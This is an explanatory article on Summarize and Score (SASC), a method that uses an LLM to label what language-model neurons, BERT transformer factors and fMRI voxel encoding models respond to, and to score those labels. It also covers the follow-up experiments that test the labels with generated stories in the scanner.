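# Summarize and Score (SASC): explaining black-box text modules in natural language

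## How SASC produces and scores an explanation

Summarize and Score (SASC) describes in words what a component of a computer model responds to. It works on anything that turns text into a number. It finds short phrases that raise the number, has a large language model (LLM) name what the phrases have in common, and checks that name against newly written text. The output is a label of a few words, such as "food preparation", and a score that indicates how much to trust the label.

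The need for such labels comes from two fields. An LLM contains many neurons, units that each output a number, the activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The activations are easy to read, but to work out that a given neuron responds to, say, injuries, a person has to work through a list of examples. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain. They record people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity, and fit an encoding model, which predicts from the words how strongly one voxel will respond. A voxel is the smallest unit of volume in the scan, here a cube 2.6 mm on a side, and one person's cortex contains roughly 90,000 of them, too many to label by hand.

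*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) introduced SASC to automate the work of explaining text modules. Singh and Hsu wrote the paper with Richard Antonello, Shailee Jain, Alexander Huth, Bin Yu and Jianfeng Gao, a team from Microsoft Research, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley. They posted a first version in May 2023 and a revision in November 2023, and presented the work at an explainable AI workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. The workshop abstract covers only the tests on language models and constructed examples. The brain results are in the posted versions.

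### Text modules and black boxes

A text module is any function f that takes a text and returns one number. The encoding model of a single voxel already does this. A neuron gives one activation per token, so the user averages the activations over the whole text. For example, if a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on the three words "cut the apples" (invented figures), the module's response is 0.4. Because of this averaging, a neuron that reacts sharply to one word can end up with the same response as a neuron that reacts mildly to all three.

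SASC treats the module as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. It doesn't need access to a network's weights or internal computations, so the same program can handle both a neuron and a patch of cortex. A module can be as simple as the quick-start example in the team's code (in Microsoft's *automated-brain-explanations*), a one-line Python function that returns the length of a string.

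### Earlier work on reading units from their top phrases

Researchers were inferring a unit's role from the phrases that activate it most before SASC. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016; revised version published in *Computational Linguistics*, 2017), Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi ran image captions through a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and recorded every hidden unit's activation at each word. For each unit, they sorted the contexts by activation and examined the top 20 trigrams (runs of three words). One unit's list included "cables on it", "camera parts and" and "cords and cables", and they concluded that it responded to home electronics. They did all the summarizing by eye, which is fine for a handful of units.

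In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) labeled units without a human reader. They studied convolutional networks trained to classify or translate text, averaged each unit's activation over all positions in a sentence, and retrieved the training sentences with the highest averages. A parser, which splits a sentence into its grammatical parts, then supplied every word and phrase in those sentences as a candidate concept, along with smaller pieces of words. To rank the candidates, they repeated each one until it filled a sentence of average length ("the ball the ball the ball") and measured the unit's mean activation. The top three candidates became the unit's label, such as "legal", "law" and "legislative" for one unit.

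Labels of this kind are always strings copied from the training data. A parser can return "cucumber" or "apples", but it can return "food preparation" only if those words appear in one of the top sentences. SASC uses an LLM to identify a theme from the examples even when none of them mentions it.

### Step 1: summarizing the strongest n-grams

The user first picks a corpus, the text to search. The program extracts every unique n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) from it, feeds each one to the module separately, and ranks them by the module's response. Singh and colleagues used trigrams by default, though some of their published examples are only two words long. The program then draws 30 n-grams at random from the top 50 and puts them in a prompt for the helper LLM, the model that does SASC's summarizing and writing. Singh and colleagues used GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) as the helper. The prompt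 contains the phrases, the question "What is a common theme among these phrases?" and the opening of an answer for the helper to complete. The helper generates five completions, each of which is a candidate explanation.

SASC draws 30 trigrams at random from the top 50, although taking the top 30 would be simpler. The highest-ranked trigrams tend to include many near-duplicates, since neighboring trigrams from one sentence share two of their three words, and a few of these can skew the theme. With a random draw, each of the top 50 has a 60% chance of being included, and the five strongest are all included only about 7% of the time. The candidate explanations are therefore based on a wider range of strong responses, and a second run on the same module gives the helper a partly different set of trigrams.

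The choice of corpus matters because a theme that never occurs in the corpus cannot appear among the top n-grams. Microsoft's quick-start example shows how a corpus can suggest the wrong explanation. Its module measures string length, and its corpus has eight entries: "red", "blue", "x", "1", "2", "hippopotamus", "elephant" and "rhinoceros". The three longest strings are all animals, so a person who saw only the top of the ranking would guess that the module responds to large animals, and an LLM probably would too. Adding "photosynthesis" and "constitutional" to the corpus would rule out that guess.

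Real corpora also skew explanations, but less obviously. Encyclopedia articles often mention place names and sports seasons but rarely family quarrels, while podcast stories do the reverse, so the same module could get a different explanation from each. Three words are also too few to convey anything that takes a paragraph to develop, such as a change of mind halfway through a story.

A larger corpus widens the range of possible labels but takes more computing time, since the module has to process every unique n-gram. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has about 9.2 million unique trigrams, while the spoken stories from the brain study have 140,000. A single pass through a network gives the activations of all its neurons, so labelling a thousand neurons doesn't have to take a thousand separate searches. The brain module has to be a fitted model because playing even 140,000 phrases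 to a person in a scanner, at one every two seconds, would take about 78 hours.

### Step 2: scoring the candidates

A label built from the top n-grams will nearly always fit the top n-grams, so checking it against them would prove little. SASC uses new text instead. For each of the five candidates, the helper LLM writes ten strings that fit the label and ten that have nothing to do with it. The prompt for the matching strings reads "Generate 10 phrases that are similar to the concept of", followed by the label. The program tidies the replies (it splits up bulleted lists, converts everything to lower case and strips spare spaces) and runs all twenty strings through the module. It then computes

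explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)] / σ_f

Here Text⁺ is the set of strings that fit the label, Text⁻ is the set of unrelated strings, and E is the average. The divisor σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's responses over the corpus of n-grams, so a score of 2σ_f means that the module's average response is two standard deviations higher for text that fits the label than for unrelated text. The score has no upper limit. It is zero when the two averages are equal and negative when unrelated text gets the stronger average response.

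Dividing by σ_f lets a user compare modules whose outputs are on different scales. Replacing f with a·f + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the score, because b cancels in the subtraction and a multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation. A neuron with activations in the hundreds therefore gets no advantage over a voxel model with predictions near zero.

Na and colleagues had already checked their labels with a very similar quantity. They took a unit's mean activation on text containing the concept, subtracted its mean on training sentences without the concept, and divided by the gap between the unit's highest and lowest activation on the training set. That gap depends on two extreme sentences, while σ_f depends on every n-gram in the corpus. The bigger change is that Na and colleagues tested a concept on text containing the concept's own words, whereas SASC's test phrases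 need not share any words with the n-grams used to generate the label, which makes the test harder to pass by accident.

The program returns the highest-scoring candidate and its score. Selecting by score improved the labels on modules with known answers. However, ten strings on each side of the comparison is a small sample, and the highest of five noisy scores will tend to overstate how good the chosen candidate is.

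### From sliced cucumber to food preparation

In the brain study, the n-grams that drew the strongest responses from one voxel's encoding model included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake". These three phrases share no words, but SASC's final label for the voxel was "food preparation".

The paper does not give the responses behind that choice, so the test strings and numbers below are invented. In this example, σ_f is 0.8 and two of the five candidates are "food preparation" and "fruit and vegetables". For "food preparation", the helper writes ten phrases such as "peel the potatoes" and "whisking two eggs", and the module's responses to them average 2.4. Its responses to the ten unrelated phrases, such as "a signed contract" and "the late train", average 0.4. The score is (2.4 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 2.5σ_f.

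For "fruit and vegetables", the helper writes phrases such as "a ripe pear" and "fields of cabbage". These describe food but not its preparation, and the module's average response to them is only 1.6. The average response to unrelated text is again 0.4, so the score is (1.6 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 1.5σ_f. If the other three candidates also score below 2.5σ_f, SASC returns "food preparation" with a score of 2.5σ_f.

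Both labels would have seemed reasonable to someone reading the original list, since cucumbers and apples are fruit and vegetables and shiitake mushrooms are similar. Distinguishing the labels required new phrases that separated produce from cooking. For the real voxel, the published label scored at least 1σ_f.

### Three assumptions

Singh and colleagues state three assumptions behind the procedure. The first is that a short label for the module exists. Some modules are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. If a neuron responds to both legal terms and bird names, the 30 phrases in the prompt will be a mixture, and the helper has to pick one theme or give a vague label. SASC gave the vague label "people, places, or things" to a component of the language model BERT that human readers had labelled "past tense".

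SASC also describes only a module's strongest responses, because it draws on only the top 50 n-grams. This leaves out phrases that produce moderate responses and phrases that push a module far below its usual level. For example, if a voxel's response drops whenever a story mentions numbers, SASC would not label that behavior. The SASC paper suggests that a different way of selecting n-grams could extend the method to the rest of a module's behavior.

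SASC also relies on the helper LLM to summarize phrases accurately and to write text that fits the label. Scoring gives some protection against a bad summary, because text written for a wrong label will usually get a weak response from the module. But SASC doesn't check that the text fits the label, so a correct label can score poorly if, for example, the helper is given "counting or measuring time" and writes ten phrases about antique clocks. Changing the helper can therefore change both the labels and the scores. Anyone repeating the original experiments has to change it, because OpenAI's notice to developers, *GPT-4 API general availability*, told users of text-davinci-003 to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model trained in a similar way, by January 4, 2024.

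## Tests on constructed modules and on BERT

Nobody knows the correct labels for a language model's neurons, so Singh and colleagues first tested SASC on modules they had built themselves, for which they knew the right answer. The benchmark *FIND* (2023) tests description methods on functions of known structure for the same reason. Singh and colleagues then turned to Google's BERT (2018), because other researchers had already labelled some of its components by hand.

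### Fifty-four modules with known answers

Each of the 54 modules has a keyphrase, such as "math" or "spam", and responds most strongly to text that is close to it in meaning. To measure closeness, Singh and colleagues used an embedding model called Instructor. It turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of a text x and k is the keyphrase, the module computes

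f(x) = −‖e(x) − e(k)‖

A module's response is the negative straight-line distance between the embeddings of the text and the module's keyphrase. The response reaches its maximum of zero when the text is the keyphrase, and it drops as the text's meaning becomes less similar. The "math" module should therefore give a higher number to "solve the equation" than to "wash the dishes".

The keyphrases describe 54 datasets of real text, on subjects ranging from film reviews to people in need of shelter. In the default setting, SASC took its n-grams from the module's own dataset, and its label meant essentially the same as the keyphrase 88% of the time. Singh and colleagues judged the matches by hand and averaged the results over three runs. An automatic measure of similarity between label and keyphrase ranked the methods and settings in the same order.

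Two other settings made the task harder. In one, the n-grams came from a randomly chosen dataset among the 54, so SASC might have to identify a "math" module from sentences about terrorism. In the other, the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 3σ_f to the module's responses while SASC ranked the n-grams, so only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking came from the module. They also ran every setting without the scoring step, using the helper LLM's summary unchanged.

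| Setting | Correct with scoring | Correct without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Random dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Added noise | 68% | 46% |

Scoring adds 13 percentage points in the first two settings and 22 in the third. The gain is probably larger in the third because the noise scrambled the list of top n-grams but didn't affect the responses to the test sentences. Some of the five candidates were bad, but SASC could still pick out a good one if there was one. A module that was noisy at both stages would gain less.

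Earlier evidence suggests that checking candidates helps. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used the same 54 datasets for a harder task, in which a system sees sentences from two classes and describes how they differ. GPT-3 proposed descriptions, and a second model re-ranked them by testing each on 400 pairs of sentences. Without re-ranking, the top five descriptions from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 not trained for the task included one close to the human description for 4 of the 54 datasets. Re-ranking raised that to 17. The best system, which used a larger GPT-3 trained for the task, reached 41 (76%).

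Singh and colleagues compared SASC with two other methods, and both did badly. The first constructs text that drives the module's response as high as possible, using gradients, which indicate how the response would change with small changes to the input. It needs access to the module's internals and still found the right answer only 9% of the time, because the text it constructs rarely reads as a description of anything. The second, topic modelling, sorts the n-grams into 100 groups of words that tend to occur together. It got 11%, even though the team counted a success if the keyphrase matched any of the top five words in any of the five best topics. All the modules shared one set of topics, few of which fitted a particular module.

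SASC's own settings mattered much less. Using two-word phrases instead of trigrams gave 82%. LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, gave 87% when it replaced GPT-3 as the summarizer and 85% when it replaced GPT-3 in writing the test sentences. With standard errors of three or four points, neither LLaMA-2 result is clearly different from 88%. However, smaller versions of GPT-3 generally produced worse labels.

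In all three settings, labels with higher explanation scores were more often correct. This is the main evidence that the score can indicate how much to trust a label.

### Why this is an easy test

A module built from one keyphrase always has a short, correct label, which a real neuron may lack. Its response also changes gradually with meaning, so the sentences the helper writes from a nearly correct label get nearly the top response. This makes a link between score and accuracy almost inevitable for these modules. The link could be much weaker for a neuron that responds to commas, or to two unrelated topics.

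For some datasets, the keyphrases also leave out the opinion, which is harder to identify than the subject. The modules for text against Hillary Clinton and text supporting her both have the keyphrase "Hillary", and the datasets for and against environmentalism share "environmentalism". SASC only has to name the subject, whereas Zhong and colleagues compared their system's output with descriptions that included the opinion.

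Some of the wrong answers are close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". The failure on "ungrammatical", for which SASC returned "language", is more instructive. The module measures distance from the word "ungrammatical", and text about grammar is probably closer to that word in meaning than a sentence with a grammatical mistake is. "Language" may then be a fair description of what the module computes, even though it counts as wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that some failures may come from modules that represent their keyphrase imperfectly, and others from patterns that n-grams can't capture. Both problems probably apply to grammar, since most three-word pieces of a correct sentence are ungrammatical by themselves.

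The label "language" is also too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes this as a common fault in automatic labels. SASC's scoring step does little to detect it. A grammar module will respond more strongly to sentences about language in general than to sentences about the weather, and SASC never compares the sentences about language with sentences about a closely related subject.

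### Transformer factors

At each layer, BERT represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers. Taken singly, these numbers have no clear meaning. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, looked for more readable units by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. They called the directions transformer factors and modelled a vector x as

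x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

The columns of Φ are the factors, α holds the amount of each factor in the vector, and ε is a small leftover error. Because there are 1,500 factors for 768 dimensions, a handful of factors is enough to describe each vector, so nearly all the entries of α are zero.

Dictionary learning finds Φ by alternating between two steps. The first holds Φ fixed and finds the coefficients α that best reproduce a batch of vectors, with a penalty on their total size that drives most of them to zero. The second holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts Φ to reduce the error. Yun and colleagues gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate, and ran 200,000 rounds in about two days on one consumer graphics card. They learned a single dictionary for all of BERT's layers. Each layer adds its output to what it receives from the layer below, so a direction that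 appears early can persist, and a reader can follow the same factor through later layers.

At the input layer, for example, factor 30 responds to every sense of the word "left", including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, its strongest responses are all to the verb, as in "he left his family". Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with hand-marked parts of speech. A classifier using only factor 30's value at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a full BERT model trained to tag parts of speech.

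Singh and colleagues turn a factor at a given layer into a text module that runs a phrase through BERT, averages the vectors of all its tokens at that layer, solves for the coefficients of the average, and returns the factor's coefficient. BERT has 13 layers including the input layer, which makes 19,500 possible modules. The original method gives a factor a separate value for each word. Averaging the vectors instead dilutes a factor that is strong in only one token, and the penalty on large coefficients may shrink it further.

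### Scores fall in the deeper layers

SASC's labels for transformer factors have a mean explanation score of 1.77σ_f. The scores are highest in the lower layers and decline with depth.

One reason is that n-grams capture less of what factors respond to in later layers. Yun and colleagues found that the factors that emerge early mostly pick out one sense of a word, which a trigram can often show. Later factors respond to patterns that run across a sentence or more. Factor 297 at layer 10 responds to repetition, and one of its strongest examples contains the phrase "can't get you out of my head" twice. A trigram is too short to include this repetition, and SASC labelled the factor "versions or translations". Factor 322 responds to biographical openings that combine a name, a birth date, a family relation and a career, but SASC labelled it "weapons and warfare".

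SASC also loses information about position, because it gives each n-gram to the module as a complete text. The first word of a trigram is always the first word of the input. A module that responded only to the closing line of a letter would never receive that line at the end of a letter. Longer n-grams would recover some context but require more computation. On the constructed modules, 4-grams did about as well as trigrams, but the same may not hold for BERT's deeper layers, because a module built from a keyphrase doesn't depend on context.

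### SASC's labels against human labels

Yun and colleagues had written their labels after reading, in context, the words that most activated each factor. Singh and colleagues computed an explanation score for 31 of these labels and compared each score with that of SASC's label for the same factor at the same layer. SASC's label scored higher in 19 of the 31 (61%). The mean score was 1.6σ_f for SASC's labels and 1.0σ_f for the human ones. Singh and colleagues concluded that SASC's labels can be similar in quality to human labels, with no manual work.

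The individual scores support this less well than the averages do. Seven of the 31 pairs, with the longer labels shortened:

| Layer, factor | Human label | Score (σ_f) | SASC label | Score (σ_f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | "mind" (noun) | 0.77 | thinking, remembering, and having memories | 11.19 |
| 10, 195 | consecutive nouns (enumerating) | −0.83 | aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature | 9.83 |
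| 4, 30 | "left" (verb): leaving, exiting | 4.44 | leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| 4, 33 | "light" (noun) | 6.25 | light | 3.43 |
| 10, 42 | something unfortunate happened | 2.43 | wrongdoing or illegal activity | 1.97 |
| 10, 13 | unit exchange with parentheses | −0.11 | names of places, people, or things | −0.10 |
| 10, 297 | repetitive structure detector | −0.36 | versions or translations | 0.98 |

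The first two rows account for the whole gap in means. Without them, the mean is about 0.99σ_f for SASC and 1.11σ_f for the human labels. (These and the other totals and averages in this comparison are recalculated from the published scores, not reported by Singh and colleagues.) SASC still leads on the median, at 0.47σ_f against 0.19σ_f over all 31 pairs. But 12 of its 19 wins, some by as little as 0.01σ_f, are in the 16 pairs where both labels failed, scoring below 1σ_f. In the other 15 pairs, at least one label describes the factor reasonably well by this measure, and the human label wins eight while SASC wins seven.

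A count of 19 out of 31 is weak evidence. A fair coin would land heads at least 19 times in 31 flips about 14% of the time, and the 31 pairs cover only 25 different factors, since some factors appear at two or three layers.

The design of the contest also favors SASC. SASC's label is the highest-scoring of five candidates, and the same kind of score then decides the winner. The human label wasn't selected this way, and the people who wrote it weren't trying to get a high score from an LLM's test sentences. Singh and colleagues concede that the synthetic text can bias the scores if the helper writes unsuitable unrelated sentences, and they suggest using a large set of neutral text instead. That would replace only the unrelated sentences, and the helper would still write the ones that are supposed to fit the label.

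Those sentences seem to affect the scores a great deal. "Leaving or being left" and the human label for factor 30 at layer 4 mean nearly the same thing, yet their scores differ by more than 3.5σ_f. The two labels for factor 33 both amount to "light", yet one scores almost twice as high as the other. These differences presumably come from which ten phrases the helper wrote, and perhaps from whether the phrases contained the word itself, since the quality of the labels can't explain differences that large.

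Factor 195 is the clearest case of a good label with a bad score. Yun and colleagues examined the 200 words that activated it most at layer 10 and found that all of them appeared in lists of nouns, such as "boxing, chess, cycling, drama". Their label, "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", is clumsy but evidently right, yet it scored −0.83σ_f. The helper probably wrote phrases about counting or grammar, whereas the factor responds to actual lists. SASC's winning label, "art, music, literature, history, and technology", is itself a list and scored 9.83σ_f. If the helper wrote lists to match it, that score is evidence for the human label.

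The human labels' scores also decline with depth, averaging 2.2σ_f at layer 8 and below but only 0.19σ_f at layer 10, although the people who wrote the labels saw the full context. Better labels alone would therefore not raise the deep layers' scores to the level of the early ones. Short test phrases and averaging over tokens hide much of what these factors do, whoever writes the label.

### Labels and classification tasks

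Singh and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the explanation score. If a classifier relies heavily on a factor, the factor's label should be relevant to the classifier's task. They used three standard datasets: AG News (headlines, sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology), SST2 (film reviews, positive or negative) and Emotion (tweets, sorted into six emotions). For each dataset, they represented every text by its 19,500 factor coefficients and fitted a sparse logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives most of its inputs a weight of zero. They then judged by hand whether the label of each of the 25 factors with the largest weights was relevant to the task.

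The share of relevant labels, averaged over three fits, was 0.96 for AG News, 0.44 for SST2 and 0.35 for Emotion. Some matches are convincing. "Professional sports teams" has a large weight for AG News, and "something being incorrect or wrong" has the largest weight for SST2, toward a negative review.

There is no comparison with factors chosen at random, which matters most for AG News. Its four categories are so broad that a label like "geography" can count as relevant to world news, and a dictionary learned from Wikipedia is bound to contain many factors for places, sports and companies. A score of 0.96 is good if half of all factors would count as relevant, but means very little if nine in ten would.

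The judging seems to have been generous too. A share of 0.96 over three fits of 25 labels means that only three labels were judged irrelevant. Yet the one AG News fit whose labels Singh and colleagues print in full includes four that seem irrelevant to sorting the news: "such", "activity or process", "end with the word until" and "many of them contain unknown words or names". If this fit is one of the three, they must have counted at least one of these as relevant.

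The 25 labels also aren't 25 separate successes, because many of them describe the same factor at different layers. Ten of the entries in that AG News fit are factor 378 at ten different layers, and nine of the ten have a label about sports or sports teams. In the printed SST2 fit, three factors supply 11 of the 25 entries: one for wrongness, one for hatred and disgust, and one for negation. SASC labelled each factor afresh at every layer, so the agreement between layers shows that its labels are fairly stable.

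The low share for Emotion is hard to interpret. In the printed fit, the factor with the largest weight is labelled "types of road interchanges", and others have labels such as "end in oss or osses". These labels may be wrong, or they may be right and the classifier relies on accidental patterns in the tweets. To help tell which, one could change the input text to raise or lower one factor and check whether the predicted emotion changes.

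## Explaining brain responses, and testing the explanations in the scanner

For their third test case, Singh and colleagues used encoding models of single voxels in the human brain as the text modules. They fitted these models to public fMRI recordings of three people, who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. The scanner took a reading every two seconds, giving roughly 33,000 readings per voxel.

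To build the encoding models, they fed the story transcripts to LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 30 billion parameters, and took the activations at its 18th layer. Blood oxygen peaks several seconds after nerve cells fire, so an encoding model predicts a voxel's response from the words the person heard two to eight seconds earlier:

ŷ(t) = w₂·h(t − 2) + w₄·h(t − 4) + w₆·h(t − 6) + w₈·h(t − 8)

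Here ŷ(t) is the predicted response at time t (in seconds), h(t) is LLaMA's activation vector for the words at that time, and w₂ to w₈ are lists of weights. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, finds a separate set of weights for every voxel. Singh and colleagues tested the fit by correlating the predictions with recorded responses to three further stories. The participants had heard each of these stories five or ten times, and averaging the responses over the repeats reduced the noise.

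### Labels for 1,500 voxels

They then ran SASC on 1,500 voxels, 500 from each person. They picked voxels that the encoding models predicted well and whose weights differed widely, so that the labels would cover many themes. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.35 for these voxels, so a typical model accounts for about an eighth of the variation in its voxel's response.

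Besides "food preparation", the published examples include:

| Label | Brain area | Some of the top n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| looking or staring in some way | face patch in the frontal lobe | "eyed her suspiciously", "wink at" |
| relationships and loss | face patch in the temporal lobe | "girlfriend now ex", "lost my husband" |
| physical injury or pain | Broca's area | "pulled a muscle", "burned the skin" |
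| counting or measuring time | hand area of the premotor cortex | "weeks became months", "three more seconds" |
| laughter or amusement | temporal face patch, auditory cortex | "started to laugh", "funny guy" |

Some of SASC's labels agree with what neuroscientists already knew from pictures and sounds. A label about looking appears in an area that responds to faces, and one about laughter appears in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sound of laughter. Other labels are more specific than the categories in earlier maps of language in the brain, such as "physical injury or pain" rather than "emotion".

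The mean explanation score over all 1,500 voxels was 1.27σ_f, compared with 1.77σ_f for BERT. The voxel models scored slightly lower than BERT's early layers and slightly higher than its last ones.

Singh and colleagues also sorted the labels into ten topics. Most topics were about as common for voxels as for BERT's transformer factors, but a topic combining social words (relationships, communication, family) and physical ones (action, movement) was much more common for voxels. This fits earlier work, which found that voxels differ mainly in whether they respond more to social or physical concepts. Part of the gap may come from the text, though, because the voxel models learned from people's responses to personal stories and the BERT dictionary from Wikipedia. That difference remains even if SASC searches the same corpus for both.

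### Fitting the model is not fitting the brain

SASC queries only the encoding model. If the model is wrong about its voxel, SASC can produce a label that describes the model very well but is false of the brain, and the explanation score does not reflect the error. Among the 1,500 voxels, the correlation between a model's prediction error and its label's score was 0.01, so labels scored about as well for less accurate models as for more accurate ones.

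The 2023 paper includes one check against real brain responses. If a voxel's label is right, the voxel should respond more when a story is closer in meaning to that label. For each response recorded during the three test stories, Singh and colleagues used the embedding model Instructor to measure how close the words the person had just heard were in meaning to the voxel's label. They then computed the rank correlation between this closeness and the recorded response.

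The average correlation was 0.033 (standard error 0.002), which is clearly above zero but tiny. Singh and colleagues expected a low figure because a label of a few words may match very little in three stories. For example, a "food preparation" label can't predict much if nobody in the stories cooks. They also note that published correlations for predicting voxels from language often lie between 0.01 and 0.1. However, these voxels were unusually predictable, and the full encoding models reached 0.35 on them. The paper also doesn't report what happens if the labels are swapped between voxels, so some of the 0.033 could come from something that most of the labels share.

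### Writing stories to test the labels

A better test is to write text on the label's theme and see whether the voxel responds. The same seven researchers did this in a follow-up paper, *A generative framework to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They later renamed the method generative causal testing and revised the paper in 2026. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted it, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026).

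The same three people took part. The team generated the labels with SASC, now using GPT-4 as the helper LLM and n-grams of one to three words. From 500 labelled voxels per person, they kept the 40 whose encoding models were most stable (a measure described below) and picked 17 of those by hand to get a variety of labels. GPT-4 then wrote stories of 17 paragraphs, one per label. The team prompted it to begin a long, coherent story with a paragraph about the first label, then to continue the story with a paragraph about each of the other labels in turn. They also asked it to include some of the voxel's top n-grams.

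GPT-4 wrote eight stories for each person, and the team kept the best six for participant S02 and the best two for each of the other two participants. The participants read the stories in the scanner, with the words appearing on a screen at about the speed of conversation. They had listened to the original stories, so a label could succeed only if it also held for reading.

For each voxel v, the team computed a driving score:

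driving score = r(v, v) − average of r(v, j) over the other 16 paragraphs

Here r(v, j) is voxel v's average response during the paragraph written for voxel j, in standard deviations of v's response. This measure is much like SASC's explanation score, except that it uses responses from the brain and compares them with responses to the other labels' paragraphs instead of unrelated text.

### Forty-one of 51 voxels responded

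Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. About half would have done so if the labels were useless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant in each of the three people.

An increase of a fifth of a standard deviation is small, but even a perfect label could raise a voxel's response only by a limited amount. Antonello and colleagues estimated this ceiling voxel by voxel for S02, who had read six stories while the others had read two. They started from the increase that the encoding model predicted, cut off predictions too extreme for a real fMRI signal, and scaled the result down according to the model's accuracy. Where to set the cut-off is a judgment call, and the average ceiling for S02's 17 voxels ranges from 0.53 to 0.83 standard deviations depending on the choice. The average recorded increase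 was 0.26, roughly a third to a half of the ceiling. The estimate is also rough for individual voxels, since the recorded increase for the "birthdays" voxel exceeded its estimated ceiling.

The results for S02 show how far a model and a brain can diverge:

| Label | Increase predicted by the encoding model | Increase recorded in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
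| locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| birthdays | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 voxels | 1.49 | 0.26 |

"Surprise" describes the encoding model well but apparently doesn't fit the voxel itself. The models predicted too large an increase for almost every voxel, partly because a paragraph packed with words on one theme is unlike anything in the podcasts they were trained on. Even so, voxels with larger predicted increases tended to have larger recorded increases (a correlation of 0.67).

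Further checks support the idea that the theme itself caused the response. The response to the key n-grams peaked about six seconds after they appeared on the screen, as a blood oxygen signal should. When a computer voice read five of the stories aloud to S02, the effect was slightly weaker but still significant. The team also wrote stories for pairs of voxels with unrelated labels, and could generally raise the response of either voxel alone or both together.

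The stories also raised responses in other voxels that SASC had given the same label, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.19 for the target voxels. Antonello and colleagues think the target voxels responded more strongly because the stories contained those voxels' own n-grams. If so, 0.14 is the fairer estimate of the label's effect alone.

However, a voxel's response doesn't confirm the exact wording of its label. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related labels. Responses overlapped among directions, measurements and locations, and between communication and emotional expression. Antonello and colleagues doubt that anyone has a patch of cortex for birthdays. They suspect that the "birthdays" voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings, and a paragraph about a birthday party can't distinguish between the two because it describes both.

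The success rate of 41 in 51 also doesn't apply to SASC's voxel labels in general, because the team drew the 51 voxels from the most stable 8% of those it had labelled. The rest would probably do worse. Three people are also too few to tell how much the results vary from person to person. One of the three, S01, moved more than twice as much in the scanner as the others, which may have weakened the effect.

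### Why some labels failed

Ten voxels did not respond to their paragraphs, and Antonello and colleagues looked for the reason by elimination. GPT-4 might have strayed from the labels, but a check with another LLM found that the paragraphs matched their labels well, and paragraphs that matched more closely did not get larger responses. The labels might have misdescribed the encoding models, but the models did predict higher responses to the paragraphs. The remaining explanation is that the encoding models were wrong about these voxels. A model can predict responses to three test stories well and still be wrong about themes that barely appear in them.

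The stability score is meant to catch such models. For each voxel, the team fitted a second encoding model to the same scans, using activations from OPT, another 30-billion-parameter LLM from Meta. The stability score is the correlation between the two models' predictions over all the n-grams in the stories:

stability = corr(f_LLaMA(x), f_OPT(x))

The two models learn from the same brain data but start from different features. If both predict a strong response to "sliced cucumber", the preference probably comes from the brain data, but if only one does, it may be a quirk of that model's LLM. In all three people, voxels with higher stability scores responded more strongly to their paragraphs, and stability predicted success better than any other property of a voxel. The correlation held even though the team had already discarded the less stable voxels.

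The two models can agree and both be wrong, because they rely on the same noisy scans and their LLMs were trained on large amounts of similar text. But the check takes little effort, needs no new scans, and can flag labels that are likely to fail when tested in the scanner, which SASC's explanation score can't do.

### Known regions and new ones

The method also works on whole regions if SASC is given the average prediction for all the voxels in a region. Antonello and colleagues tried it on eight regions already known to neuroscientists, using separate scans to locate them in each person. Some labels match what the regions are known for, such as "body parts" for the extrastriate body area and "scenes and settings" for the parahippocampal place area. But the occipital face area, named for its response to faces, got the label "personal growth and reflection". All eight regions, including this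 one, responded significantly to their paragraphs.

Three of the eight regions respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Each also responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. To separate them, the team looked for labels that should raise one region's response while keeping the other two low, and told GPT-4 what to leave out, such as the names of real places. In participant S02, this worked for two of the three regions. "Location names" raised the response only in the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" only in the parahippocampal place area, but "spatial positioning and directions", which was meant for the occipital place area, raised it in all three. Microsoft Research reports that the method separated all three regions, which is true only of another participant, S03.

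"Unappetizing foods" is an odd label for a place area. It came from a search for what distinguishes the region from its two neighbors, which may not be what the region mainly responds to.

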